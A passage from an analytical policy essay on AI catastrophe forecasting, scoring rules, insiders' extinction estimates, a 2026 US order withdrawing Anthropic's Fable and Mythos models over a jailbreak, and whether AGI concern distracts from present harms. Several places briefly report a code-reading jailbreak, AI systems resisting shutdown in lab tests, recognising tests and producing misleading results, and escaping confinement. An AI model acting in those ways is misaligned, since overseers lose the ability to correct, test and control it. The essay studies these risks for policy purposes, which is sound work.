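A forecaster who can't explain an estimate might still deserve trust if their past forecasts were accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that past accuracy isn't a good reason to trust estimates for very unlikely events. One forecaster always reports the true probability. Another does the same, except that they report 1% for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event. The two answer different sets of questions, and the true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate how many questions are needed for the first forecaster to have a 95% chance of getting the better score.

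There are two common ways to score forecasts. The logarithmic rule uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The Brier rule squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Call the 1% floor ε. The two forecasters behave differently on only a fraction ε of questions. On those, the perfect forecaster's average advantage is of the order of ε under the logarithmic rule and ε² under the Brier rule. Averaged over all questions, the advantage shrinks to about ε² and ε³, or one in 10,000 and one in a million. Luck makes scores vary far more than that. With a variance of about 0.1 per question, the average score over N questions has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). This has to be much smaller than the advantage before anyone can see it, so:

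N ≈ 1/ε⁴ = 100 million (logarithmic rule)

N ≈ 1/ε⁶ = 1 trillion (Brier rule)

A good general record is therefore almost no evidence of whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. Such exaggeration can still be detected, so Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling it "empirically undetectable". Most of the noise in comparing forecasters' scores arises because they answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, their scores are identical on 99% of them, and on the same assumptions roughly 100,000 questions are enough to detect the exaggeration under either rule. If every question concerns an event with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. Around five of those events would happen, and the forecaster with the 1% floor would have predicted ten.

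An insurer could collect 1,000 such cases for house fires, but nobody can for human extinction or anything close to it, so the main obstacle is still the lack of a reference class.

The thought experiment also doesn't show that forecasters err on the high side. Under the Brier rule, a forecaster who called every event below 1% impossible would be exactly as hard to detect as one who called them all 1%. The logarithmic rule does penalize calling them impossible, with an infinite penalty the first time one happens. This rewards unsure forecasters for reporting the average of their range, though Narayanan and Kapoor think it pushes them towards the top. A forecaster who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2% should say about 1%. That may look inflated next to 0.01%, but the average is also what a calculation of expected loss needs.

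Their worry about who makes the forecasts is better founded. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and those who fear catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting it. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That could explain some of the gap between the two groups' forecasts. But people may also have studied the danger closely, found it convincing, and then joined the movement.

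### What insiders' estimates are worth

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied with a personal estimate, reported in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). In October, EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* reported a higher estimate from a former Google DeepMind researcher. Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, gave the highest estimate of the three.

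| Who | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 (median) | Extinction from AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Above 10% |
| Alex Turner | AI kills humanity | Within ten years | One in three |
| Geoffrey Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None given | About 50% |

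Insiders know things that outsiders don't, such as how unreleased models behave and how carefully companies test them. But their estimates depend mostly on how a superintelligence would behave, and they have never seen one either. All three chose to work on preventing AI disasters, so they were probably more worried than their colleagues to begin with, and the news is unlikely to cover an engineer who puts the risk at 0.1%.

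The science writer Philip Ball offers a less charitable explanation in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, where he says the AI industry itself has imposed the extinction story on the public. A company might well gain from seeming to build something immensely powerful. But Irving wants to pause AI development and Turner wants to slow the largest training runs, and neither policy would obviously help companies sell more AI. That suggests they are sincere, though their estimates could still be wrong.

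Irving uses 50% to convey that several fundamental debates are unresolved, not as a precise estimate. But unresolved debates don't imply any particular number. Suppose survival depends on three independent open questions, each equally likely to go well or badly. The risk is 87.5% if one bad answer is enough to kill everyone, and 12.5% if it takes all three.

Hubinger's other remarks are more useful than the 10% estimate. According to TMTPost's *Anthropic研究员称AI未来十年“灭绝人类”概率超10%*, Hubinger considers today's models low-risk and worries about superintelligence that emerges from AI improving itself. Hubinger also said that Anthropic had not found a way to align such a system and was not clearly on course to find one. Other researchers can look for evidence against that claim, for instance in Anthropic's published methods, but they can't do the same with a bare percentage.

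### Deciding without a precise number

Narayanan and Kapoor want officials to stop using probability estimates of AI catastrophe. They say experts express vague fears as precise percentages, which policymakers then interpret as vaguely as the original fears. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, put the probability of AI doom at 15% and called herself an optimist.

Estimates given in words have the same problem, but it is harder to notice. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon, without giving a figure. One official could read that as 1% and another as 30%. Calling a risk "negligible" is also an estimate, made without specifying what would show it to be wrong.

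Numbers also make it easier to see opinions change. In mid-December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Their forecast rose to 45% by 28 January and 70% by 11 February, while newspapers were still publishing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. The invasion was much easier to forecast than human extinction from AI, because there had been other invasions to learn from and the answer came within weeks. But forecasts about AI can also be tied to observable events. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The figure rose to 1.5% if AI matched teams of experts on tests such as one in virology. Officials can check whether AI has passed such a test, though the 1.5% estimate may be wrong.

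A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a more basic objection. The essay concludes that governments should not restrict AI development, because restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction. But if nobody can estimate that risk reliably, it is hard to be confident about what would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asks why the policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high.

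The essay deliberately leaves aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor justify this by arguing that people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That is reasonable when the proposal is to ban the open release of AI models. It is a much weaker reason to leave AGI out of an analysis, because including it restricts nobody.

Some decisions need only a rough idea of the probability. In the earlier worked example, extinction outweighed a decade of near-term harms if its probability over that decade was above one in 80,000. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% comes to about 0.05% a decade, or 40 times that threshold. Even if their estimate were ten times too high, extinction would still account for most of the expected deaths.

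The same people put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at one in a million, well below the threshold. Anyone who trusted them completely in 2022 could have left extinction out of an analysis ending in 2030, but not one ending in 2100. The 2026 panel's figures make it harder to justify leaving catastrophe out of the shorter analysis. Even assuming slow progress, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance that a tenth of humanity would die by 2030. That implies at least 640,000 expected deaths, more than six times the near-term total in the example.

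Thresholds help less in deciding how much to spend. In Jones's model, assuming a risk one-tenth as large could change the optimal spending from heavy to zero, and the tournament's two median estimates of the risk of extinction by 2100 differ by a factor of about eight.

Spending decisions also depend on how much a measure would reduce the risk, which forecasts of extinction usually leave out. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay compares AI with asteroids. Scientists can estimate the danger from an asteroid assuming nobody tries to deflect it, and then work out how much deflection would help. AI has no such baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable anyway to sell them. A forecaster who puts the risk at 3% may already be assuming years of successful safety work, in which case the forecast is not a reason to do less of it.

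The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed to advise a new AI safety institute without knowing how worried to be. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reasons that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This holds whether the risk falls from 50% to 49.9% or from 1% to 0.9%, so Gowers doesn't need to know the total risk to estimate the benefit. But the 0.1-point reduction is an assumption, and surveys of how likely people think extinction is can't show whether mathematicians could achieve it.

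## Is a narrow analysis more useful to people who must decide?

Some defenders of a narrow scope would keep it even if everyone agreed that AGI carried most of the risk. They argue that officials have little time and limited powers, and need analysis they can act on. Their argument combines four claims: analysts can answer narrow questions with data, the answers match powers that agencies already hold, mistakes show up soon enough to correct, and governments can justify narrow measures even to people who reject speculation about future AI. A dispute over two AI models in June 2026 is a good test of all four.

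### A narrow finding that changed a decision

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, and let only selected organisations use it. It later released Fable, which had the same underlying capabilities but more safeguards, to the public. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so the company shut off both models for everyone.

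Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. But if the account is right, a technical finding about one model led the government to withdraw a product that hundreds of millions of people could use.

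The claim about data holds up fairly well here. A competent tester can find out within days whether a jailbreak works and whether rival models can do the same thing without one. No comparable test exists for whether a future AGI would obey people. But the data did not settle what to do. Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, and that a rule against narrow jailbreaks would stop almost all new releases. The government worried about misuse by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). How much of that risk to accept depends partly on values and partly on a forecast of what spies would do with the model.

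The argument from data can also support including AGI. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that forecasts may be reasonable up to five years ahead but are almost useless for policy beyond that. This limit would have excluded AGI from most analyses a few years ago, but several of the forecasters discussed earlier now expect AGI within five years, which would put it inside the limit.

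### Do the answers match the powers?

RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* (2026) argues that catastrophic language hinders the sector-by-sector regulation that works, and gives agencies little help in deciding where to use limited resources. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives an example of such regulation. After the 2010 "Flash Crash", a sudden plunge in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced curbs, including circuit breakers that pause trading when prices move too far. They already supervised the exchanges, so they knew whom to instruct and had the authority to do it.

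No American agency had comparable authority over general-purpose AI in June 2026. The Commerce Department used export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreigners, but they ended up cutting off Americans too. Although the finding was very narrow, the available power was poorly suited to acting on it.

An analyst who considers only existing powers can't tell legislators which ones are missing. In 2023, *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argued for roughly this reason that policymakers should start with existential risk. Concern about that risk had already brought senators from both parties together, and it could direct them to obvious gaps in existing law. One gap was the lack of authority to recall a dangerous model, which mattered three years later in a case unrelated to extinction.

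### Correcting mistakes

The withdrawal may have been a mistake, but it lasted less than three weeks. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and by 1 July Anthropic had restored Fable worldwide.

The drawbacks of a policy can become obvious well before anyone knows whether it was right, as with the government's ban on Anthropic's AI models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic also promised to let federal reviewers test its most advanced models before release, and to work with other companies on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A critic could conclude that the government had overreacted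 and backed down, and a supporter that the ban had worked.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry about mistakes in the other direction. They argue that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology, whose main harms would resemble those of earlier ones, such as inequality. For instance, a licensing system that only three companies could afford to comply with might leave those companies with most of the profits for decades, which would be much harder to undo than a three-week ban.

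But people can correct mistakes only if they survive them with their institutions intact. Congress passed the Dodd–Frank Act, its main response to the 2008 financial crisis, months after unemployment had peaked at 10%. That was late for people who had lost their jobs, but Congress still had a banking system to reform. After a permanent loss of control over AI, lawmakers might have no later opportunity to legislate.

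### Justifying restrictions to people who disagree

The claim about legitimacy is different because it concerns what governments owe their citizens. Narayanan and Kapoor consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, an incoherent idea. If a government closed their laboratory to prevent superintelligence, they could object much as an atheist might object to a law based only on scripture. The comparison is imperfect because people can revise their views on AI with new evidence, but it shows why officials' sincere fear is not enough to justify a ban.

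A narrow reason is easier to justify only if people can examine it. The government gave no details of its concern in its letter to Anthropic, and the company said it had received only verbal evidence. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which calls for a classified process to decide which models need special attention and a voluntary framework for giving officials early access to them. The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

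Conner's other paper for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the president took control of AI releases without explicit authority from Congress. It warns that officials could secretly give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. The centre is a liberal think tank and a persistent critic of Trump, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also concludes that a supposedly voluntary scheme had become compulsory preapproval. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes the order as typical of an administration that prefers broad executive discretion.

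The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed in September would ban superintelligence, on a premise far more speculative than a jailbreak. But it would have to pass both houses of Congress, so opponents could read it, dispute its reasons and later campaign against the members who voted for it. Although this process would not make the premise true, it would give a sceptic more chance to contest the restriction than Anthropic's customers had in June.

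A government also needs a stronger justification for a more burdensome rule. Making a company test a model for a month burdens it far less than forbidding it to build the model, so a government can defend testing with weaker evidence. The objection that a policy lacks legitimacy is therefore much stronger against banning AGI on a guess than against requiring tests.

### Why the easiest questions may not be the right ones

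Critics of a narrow scope think near-term AI analysts study whatever is easiest to study. Researchers call this habit the "streetlight effect", after an old joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there, although he dropped them somewhere else.

The June order is a plausible example. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on their cyber capabilities. Hacking is unusually easy to measure, because a tester can give a model some software and count the vulnerabilities it finds. But the order could leave out a model that was mediocre at hacking and excellent at AI research. By contrast, Anthropic's proposed framework for regulation, published the same month, covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research. The company considers all four plausible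 in the near term.

Widening an analysis may not help if it adds questions that nobody can answer. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point by comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution. At its start, people could usefully have thought about what an industrial world would be like, but trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's and see no need to look beyond it, since they expect people to have time to prepare for whatever comes next. That follows only if AI improves slowly enough to leave people that time. They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal, which would mean funding better ways to study the questions that are now hardest to answer.

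Another reason to start early is that institutions take time to build. The June order gave agencies only 60 days to set up early access to models, but they could draw on the NSA's decades of experience with computer security, and no agency has comparable experience with loss of control. The United Nations panel describes the institutions needed for independent assessments of AI's capabilities and risks as "embryonic", and says most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of a regulatory proposal from OpenAI, found that the proposal depended on measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessors that mostly did not exist yet.

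Defenders of narrow analysis can reply that institutions built for narrow purposes are useful for other things too. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes the order's benchmark as groundwork for a later mandatory system. This is partly right, because officials who have learned to obtain an unreleased model, keep it secret and test it within a month could do the same when testing for other dangers. But someone would still have to invent the tests for those dangers, and a hacking benchmark would be little help in judging whether a model might escape its developers' control.

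### The evidence dilemma

The UN panel says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". They need evidence to make important decisions well, but AI develops faster than researchers can study it, so by the time policymakers have the evidence, it may be too late to make those decisions.

A government can safely wait only if the time between the first clear evidence and serious harm is longer than the time it needs to respond. With Mythos, about four months passed between Anthropic's announcement in April and the completion of the framework in August. The company provided some of that time by restricting access at first, which the law did not require.

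If AI time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimated in November, they would slightly more than double during a response of that length. Legislation that took two years would allow between six and seven doublings, or about a hundredfold increase. By the time the law took effect, it would apply to very different systems from the ones lawmakers had studied, though a hundredfold increase in task length does not mean a hundredfold increase in danger.

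Acting early is not always the better choice in this dilemma, because a government that acts without evidence may choose the wrong measure. Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, which means reducing the damage from a catastrophe instead of trying to predict its cause. A rural hospital with secure computers is safer from criminals, foreign spies and an AI that has escaped its developers. Much of the June order takes this approach, including help with cyber defence for hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Those measures are worthwhile under almost any forecast, but the people most worried about superintelligence doubt the measures would be enough against a system that could outthink everyone defending the hospital.

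### A million programmers at the touch of a button

Analysis of AGI has to be specific to help with decisions. Jim Mitre of RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, tried to be specific in his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). He asked what the government would do if, in the next few years, a leading company announced that its forthcoming model could produce the equivalent of a million computer programmers as capable as the top 1% of human programmers.

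Officials would first have to find out whether the announcement was true. They could already check some companies' claims, because Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let the National Institute of Standards and Technology test major models before release. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that those agreements did not include every leading developer.

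If the announcement was true, officials would next have to decide who should use the programmers first. The same abilities can help engineers find and fix flaws in a power company's software, or help an enemy use those flaws to shut off the electricity. To give defenders a head start, somebody would have to choose them and coordinate the repairs. The June 2026 order required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for this within 30 days, although the Treasury had not specifically requested money for one in its 2027 budget.

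The government would also need to decide whether it could delay the release, and under what law. The order bars using its provisions to create a licensing requirement, and the Anthropic case showed that export controls are an awkward substitute.

Perhaps the hardest decision concerns what the company does before any release. The order's voluntary framework can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days before the company shares it with other trusted partners, but it doesn't restrict the company's own use of the model. In a month, a million programmers working normal human hours would do about 83,000 years of work, and the company could direct much of that at building a more powerful model. An official who thought of AI only as a product for sale might never consider this internal use.

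None of these steps requires estimating when AGI will arrive or how likely extinction is. They don't require AGI either, since a system could write superb software and still be unable to run a lawsuit. Mitre's question is much more useful for planning than "What if AGI arrives?" because it specifies an ability, a quantity and an event that would force officials to respond.

### RAND's five problems

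Mitre also set out five national security problems that AGI could cause, but most could arise at least partly without it, judging by the last column of the table.

| Problem | Example | Could it arise without AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A first cyberattack that leaves the enemy unable to strike back | Yes, if an AI were good enough at hacking alone |
| Systemic shifts | Armies that rely on hiding lose out to armies that are good at finding | Probably, but general systems could change more at once |
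| Empowered non-experts | AI guides an amateur through making a dangerous weapon | Yes |
| Artificial entities | An AI breaks out of confinement and resists being turned off | Partly; existing systems have resisted shutdown in laboratory tests |
| Instability | A country attacks because it expects a rival to get AGI first | Yes, if leaders believe AGI is close |

Mitre suggested using the list as a rubric for the next National Defense Strategy, and it would work well for that, because a reader could check whether the strategy addressed each problem. It is less useful for choosing between policies, because the problems can call for opposite responses. A government has reason to hurry if it fears a rival's wonder weapon, but to slow down if it fears instability. In recorded remarks accompanying the testimony, Mitre advised officials to understand the technology, experiment with military uses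 and prepare contingency plans for events such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough, but he left the contents of those plans to them.

The problem of instability is already less hypothetical. In September 2026 Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Mitre gave a reason to doubt that claim in his testimony, which is that in military history, being able to adopt a technology has tended to matter more than inventing it first.

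### CNAS on the United States and China

*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, expresses the same doubt. It avoids the argument about timing by assuming that AGI exists or soon will. It then proposes five ways AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China: economic growth, influence over the world's information, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and effects on domestic politics.

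Each mechanism has limits. A country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth or power, and the system would have to do particular valuable jobs more cheaply than the alternatives. Even if an AGI could design a better submarine, for example, a shipyard would have to build it. CNAS also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be. This finding is useful to an American official who might otherwise assume China is racing towards AGI as fast as it can.

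CNAS divides the future into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. But it warns that people may be unable to tell when one phase ends and the next begins, in which case a plan for when China gets AGI would be of little use.

Some of the recommendations are specific enough for officials to start on at once, such as putting AGI on the agenda for talks with China, tracking the inputs needed to build it, and running an exercise on when the United States might intervene to stop China from developing it. The exercise would cost little and commit nobody to intervening, though it might make Beijing more suspicious if it leaked. Advice to "balance near- and long-term AI bets" is much less helpful, because officials could describe almost any budget that way. CNAS assumes AGI is developed, so it can analyse the consequences without defending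 a forecast. Without a forecast, though, officials can't tell from its scenarios how much money to take from other priorities.

### What decision makers faced in 2026

The table gives a judgement of how well a narrow analysis from 2023 to 2025 would have prepared officials for the main decisions of 2026. "Narrow" here means an analysis of the models that existed at the time and their likely misuse.

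| Decision | What officials needed to know | Would a narrow analysis have prepared them? |
|---|---|---|
| Early government access to models | How to test hacking ability, and how long it takes | Mostly |
| Withdrawing and restoring Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | How serious a jailbreak is, and who can order a recall | On jailbreaks, yes; on recalls, only if it covered legal powers |
| Emergency powers to shut down AI | Which systems are dangerous enough, and whether a shutdown would work | Partly |
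| Testing or delaying AI that does AI research | How much faster AI would improve, and what that would make possible | Mostly not |
| Banning superintelligence | Which abilities lead to it | No |

Early access is the strongest example in favor of the narrow approach. The Congressional Research Service notes that some of the tasks in the June order resemble those in President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump rescinded on returning to office in January 2025. The government had therefore already done some of the relevant work before it dropped the order behind it. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, a draft allowed reviews of up to 90 days, and the White House cut this to 30 after companies complained of delays. Evidence on how long testers need to find dangerous abilities would have been more useful in that argument than any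 theory of superintelligence.

In July, members of Congress introduced two bills on emergency powers. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow them down or shut them off, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders over an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). A narrow analysis could establish whether a company can turn off its current models across several data centres. It would be less useful for dealing with a system that had copied itself elsewhere or worked out how to prevent a shutdown.

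A narrow analysis would have been weakest on AI that does AI research. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted mandatory tests for risks from automated research, cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. To judge whether 60 days is too long or far too short, legislators need an estimate of how much each generation of AI could contribute to the next. They would have learned very little about that from a study of the chatbots of 2023, but might have learned a good deal from one that covered the following three years without any limit on capability.

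The Sanders–Casar bill requires the most foresight. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Casar said the pause would not apply to all AI. But the UN panel reports that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results, which a strict regulator might call deception. The department would have to decide which of today's abilities are harmless and which are early steps towards something uncontrollable. To do that, it would need an account of how superintelligence might develop, even if it concluded that the danger was small.

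## Does attention to AGI come at the expense of present harms?

Even an accurate analysis that covers AGI could do damage if it drew attention away from people whom AI is harming now. The journal *Nature* made this argument in a June 2023 editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A few weeks earlier, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement on the risk of extinction. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) had already suggested that stories about superintelligence might distract people from more pressing issues.

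People who call AGI a distraction may mean that the public stops caring about present harms, that money and legislators' time go to AGI instead, or that AI companies benefit from talk of AGI. O'Sullivan argues all three in the *Noema* essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025). O'Sullivan writes that debates about extinction draw attention away from people such as an Amazon warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm dictates, that governments set up task forces for hypothetical systems, and that AI companies get to pose as humanity's reluctant guardians.

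Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, also blame a way of reasoning. They take long-term risks seriously and accept that work on present and future dangers could in theory inform each other. But they argue that in a calculation that counts all future people, no present harm can outweigh even a small chance of extinction. They also object that human rights don't belong in such a calculation. Counting only people alive now, as the earlier worked example did, answers the objection about future generations but not the one about rights.

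### What alarming headlines do to public concern

The best evidence on public opinion comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). It reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024, with 9,300 people in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about either AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms such as bias, or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content differed.

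Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed the average ratings.

| What people rated | Scale | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
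| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they adjusted for the chance that some would look true by luck. After that adjustment, only the two increases in the first row and the 0.18 increase in the second were statistically significant. The headlines made people more worried about existential risk and, if anything, slightly more worried about what AI can do now. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

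Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second study fits the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed significance. It did not recur in the third study, where the figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4. But half the people in the second study were British and everyone in the third was American, so nobody has repeated the test in Britain.

A single survey also can't show the effects of years of news coverage. The main analysis uses participants' separate ratings of each harm, which don't show how they would choose between them. Someone could rate bias and extinction as equally worrying and still give money to only one campaign. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks or sign a petition for responsible AI. They did not study officials or donors, whose attention matters more for the argument about resources. No other team appears to have replicated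 the work.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, concludes from the experiment that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The data support little more than Hoes's more careful statement, in a University of Zurich press release, that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of attention to present problems.

Warnings of extinction may also have too little effect on the public to draw attention away from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) conclude that these warnings have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that concern about AI rises more when people hear about its effects on jobs, relationships and mental health than when they hear about extinction. They wrote before the warnings from AI researchers in autumn 2026, so this may have changed.

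### Where the money has gone

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, argued in October 2023 that calling hypothetical harms more important "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI*, looked for signs of such a shift in the months after AI extinction risk became a mainstream topic. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave Buolamwini's organisation $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. That rules out a sudden collapse in funding, but it is weak evidence about slower effects because foundations can take months to decide on a grant.

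Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the camp that worries about extinction, also analysed Google searches. More interest in existential risk went with slightly more interest in the Algorithmic Justice League and slightly less in copyright, but most topics showed no clear effect. Grunewald assumes that nothing else drove both kinds of search, and admits this is unrealistic.

The sums involved are now much larger. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders of AI safety that together gave about $570 million in 2025 and are expected to give $1.85 billion in 2026, though many of the figures are best guesses and some of the money is counted twice. The largest comparable effort on present concerns is probably Humanity AI. Through it, ten American foundations have committed $500 million over five years to areas such as democracy, education and work, according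 to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. Its first grants came to $18 million, according to MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Grants $18 Million to Advance People-Centered AI*.

These totals don't neatly separate AGI from present harms. The OpenAI Foundation, which accounts for $250 million of the 2026 figure, also works on AI's effects on young people. Still, the gap is wide enough to support Loi and colleagues' claim that work on long-term risk receives far more money.

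Whether AI safety funding came at the expense of work on present harms depends on what the donors would otherwise have funded. The biggest donor, Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who also support global health. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025), a post about funding in the effective altruism movement, suggests that AI and other long-term causes have been drawing money away from global health, though its 2025 figures are a rough estimate. If so, the people who lost out were more likely to be those at risk of malaria than those at risk from biased algorithms. Even that is uncertain, because Coefficient made its largest ever grant to the Against Malaria Foundation in August 2026. There is no good evidence on how much, if any, of the AI safety money would otherwise have gone to research on bias or surveillance.

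### What legislators have passed

American state legislatures have spent most of their effort on AI that people already use. AEI's *More than 1000 AI bills later* reports that a fifth of state AI bills in 2025, the largest group, concerned governments' own use of AI. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July, of which fourteen regulated companion chatbots and at least six restricted health insurers' use of AI. Only Illinois was about to pass a safety law for the most advanced models.

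Brennen also found a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination, the kind of loss critics feared. Colorado, for example, greatly narrowed its 2024 law. But Colorado has no safety law for advanced models (only California, New York and Illinois do), so it did not trade one kind of law for the other. Federal pressure is a more plausible explanation. In December 2025, President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws that were not "minimally burdensome", but spared those on child safety.

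O'Sullivan's examples are President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which covered discrimination and labour but placed its strictest duties on developers of very large models, and the institute the UK built to study extreme risks. Buolamwini nonetheless called Biden's order "quite comprehensive". The British example supports O'Sullivan better, because three of the four roundtables on risk at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023 dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers explained that existing international and domestic processes were better suited to bias and misinformation. Showing that the summit's focus was a distraction would require evidence that those processes then got less done, and O'Sullivan doesn't offer any.

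A count of laws is a crude measure of attention, since one bill on advanced models might take up more of a legislature's time than ten on chatbots. Grunewald's evidence also leaves out news coverage, so it can't show whether stories about extinction replaced stories about bias.

### Do AI companies gain?

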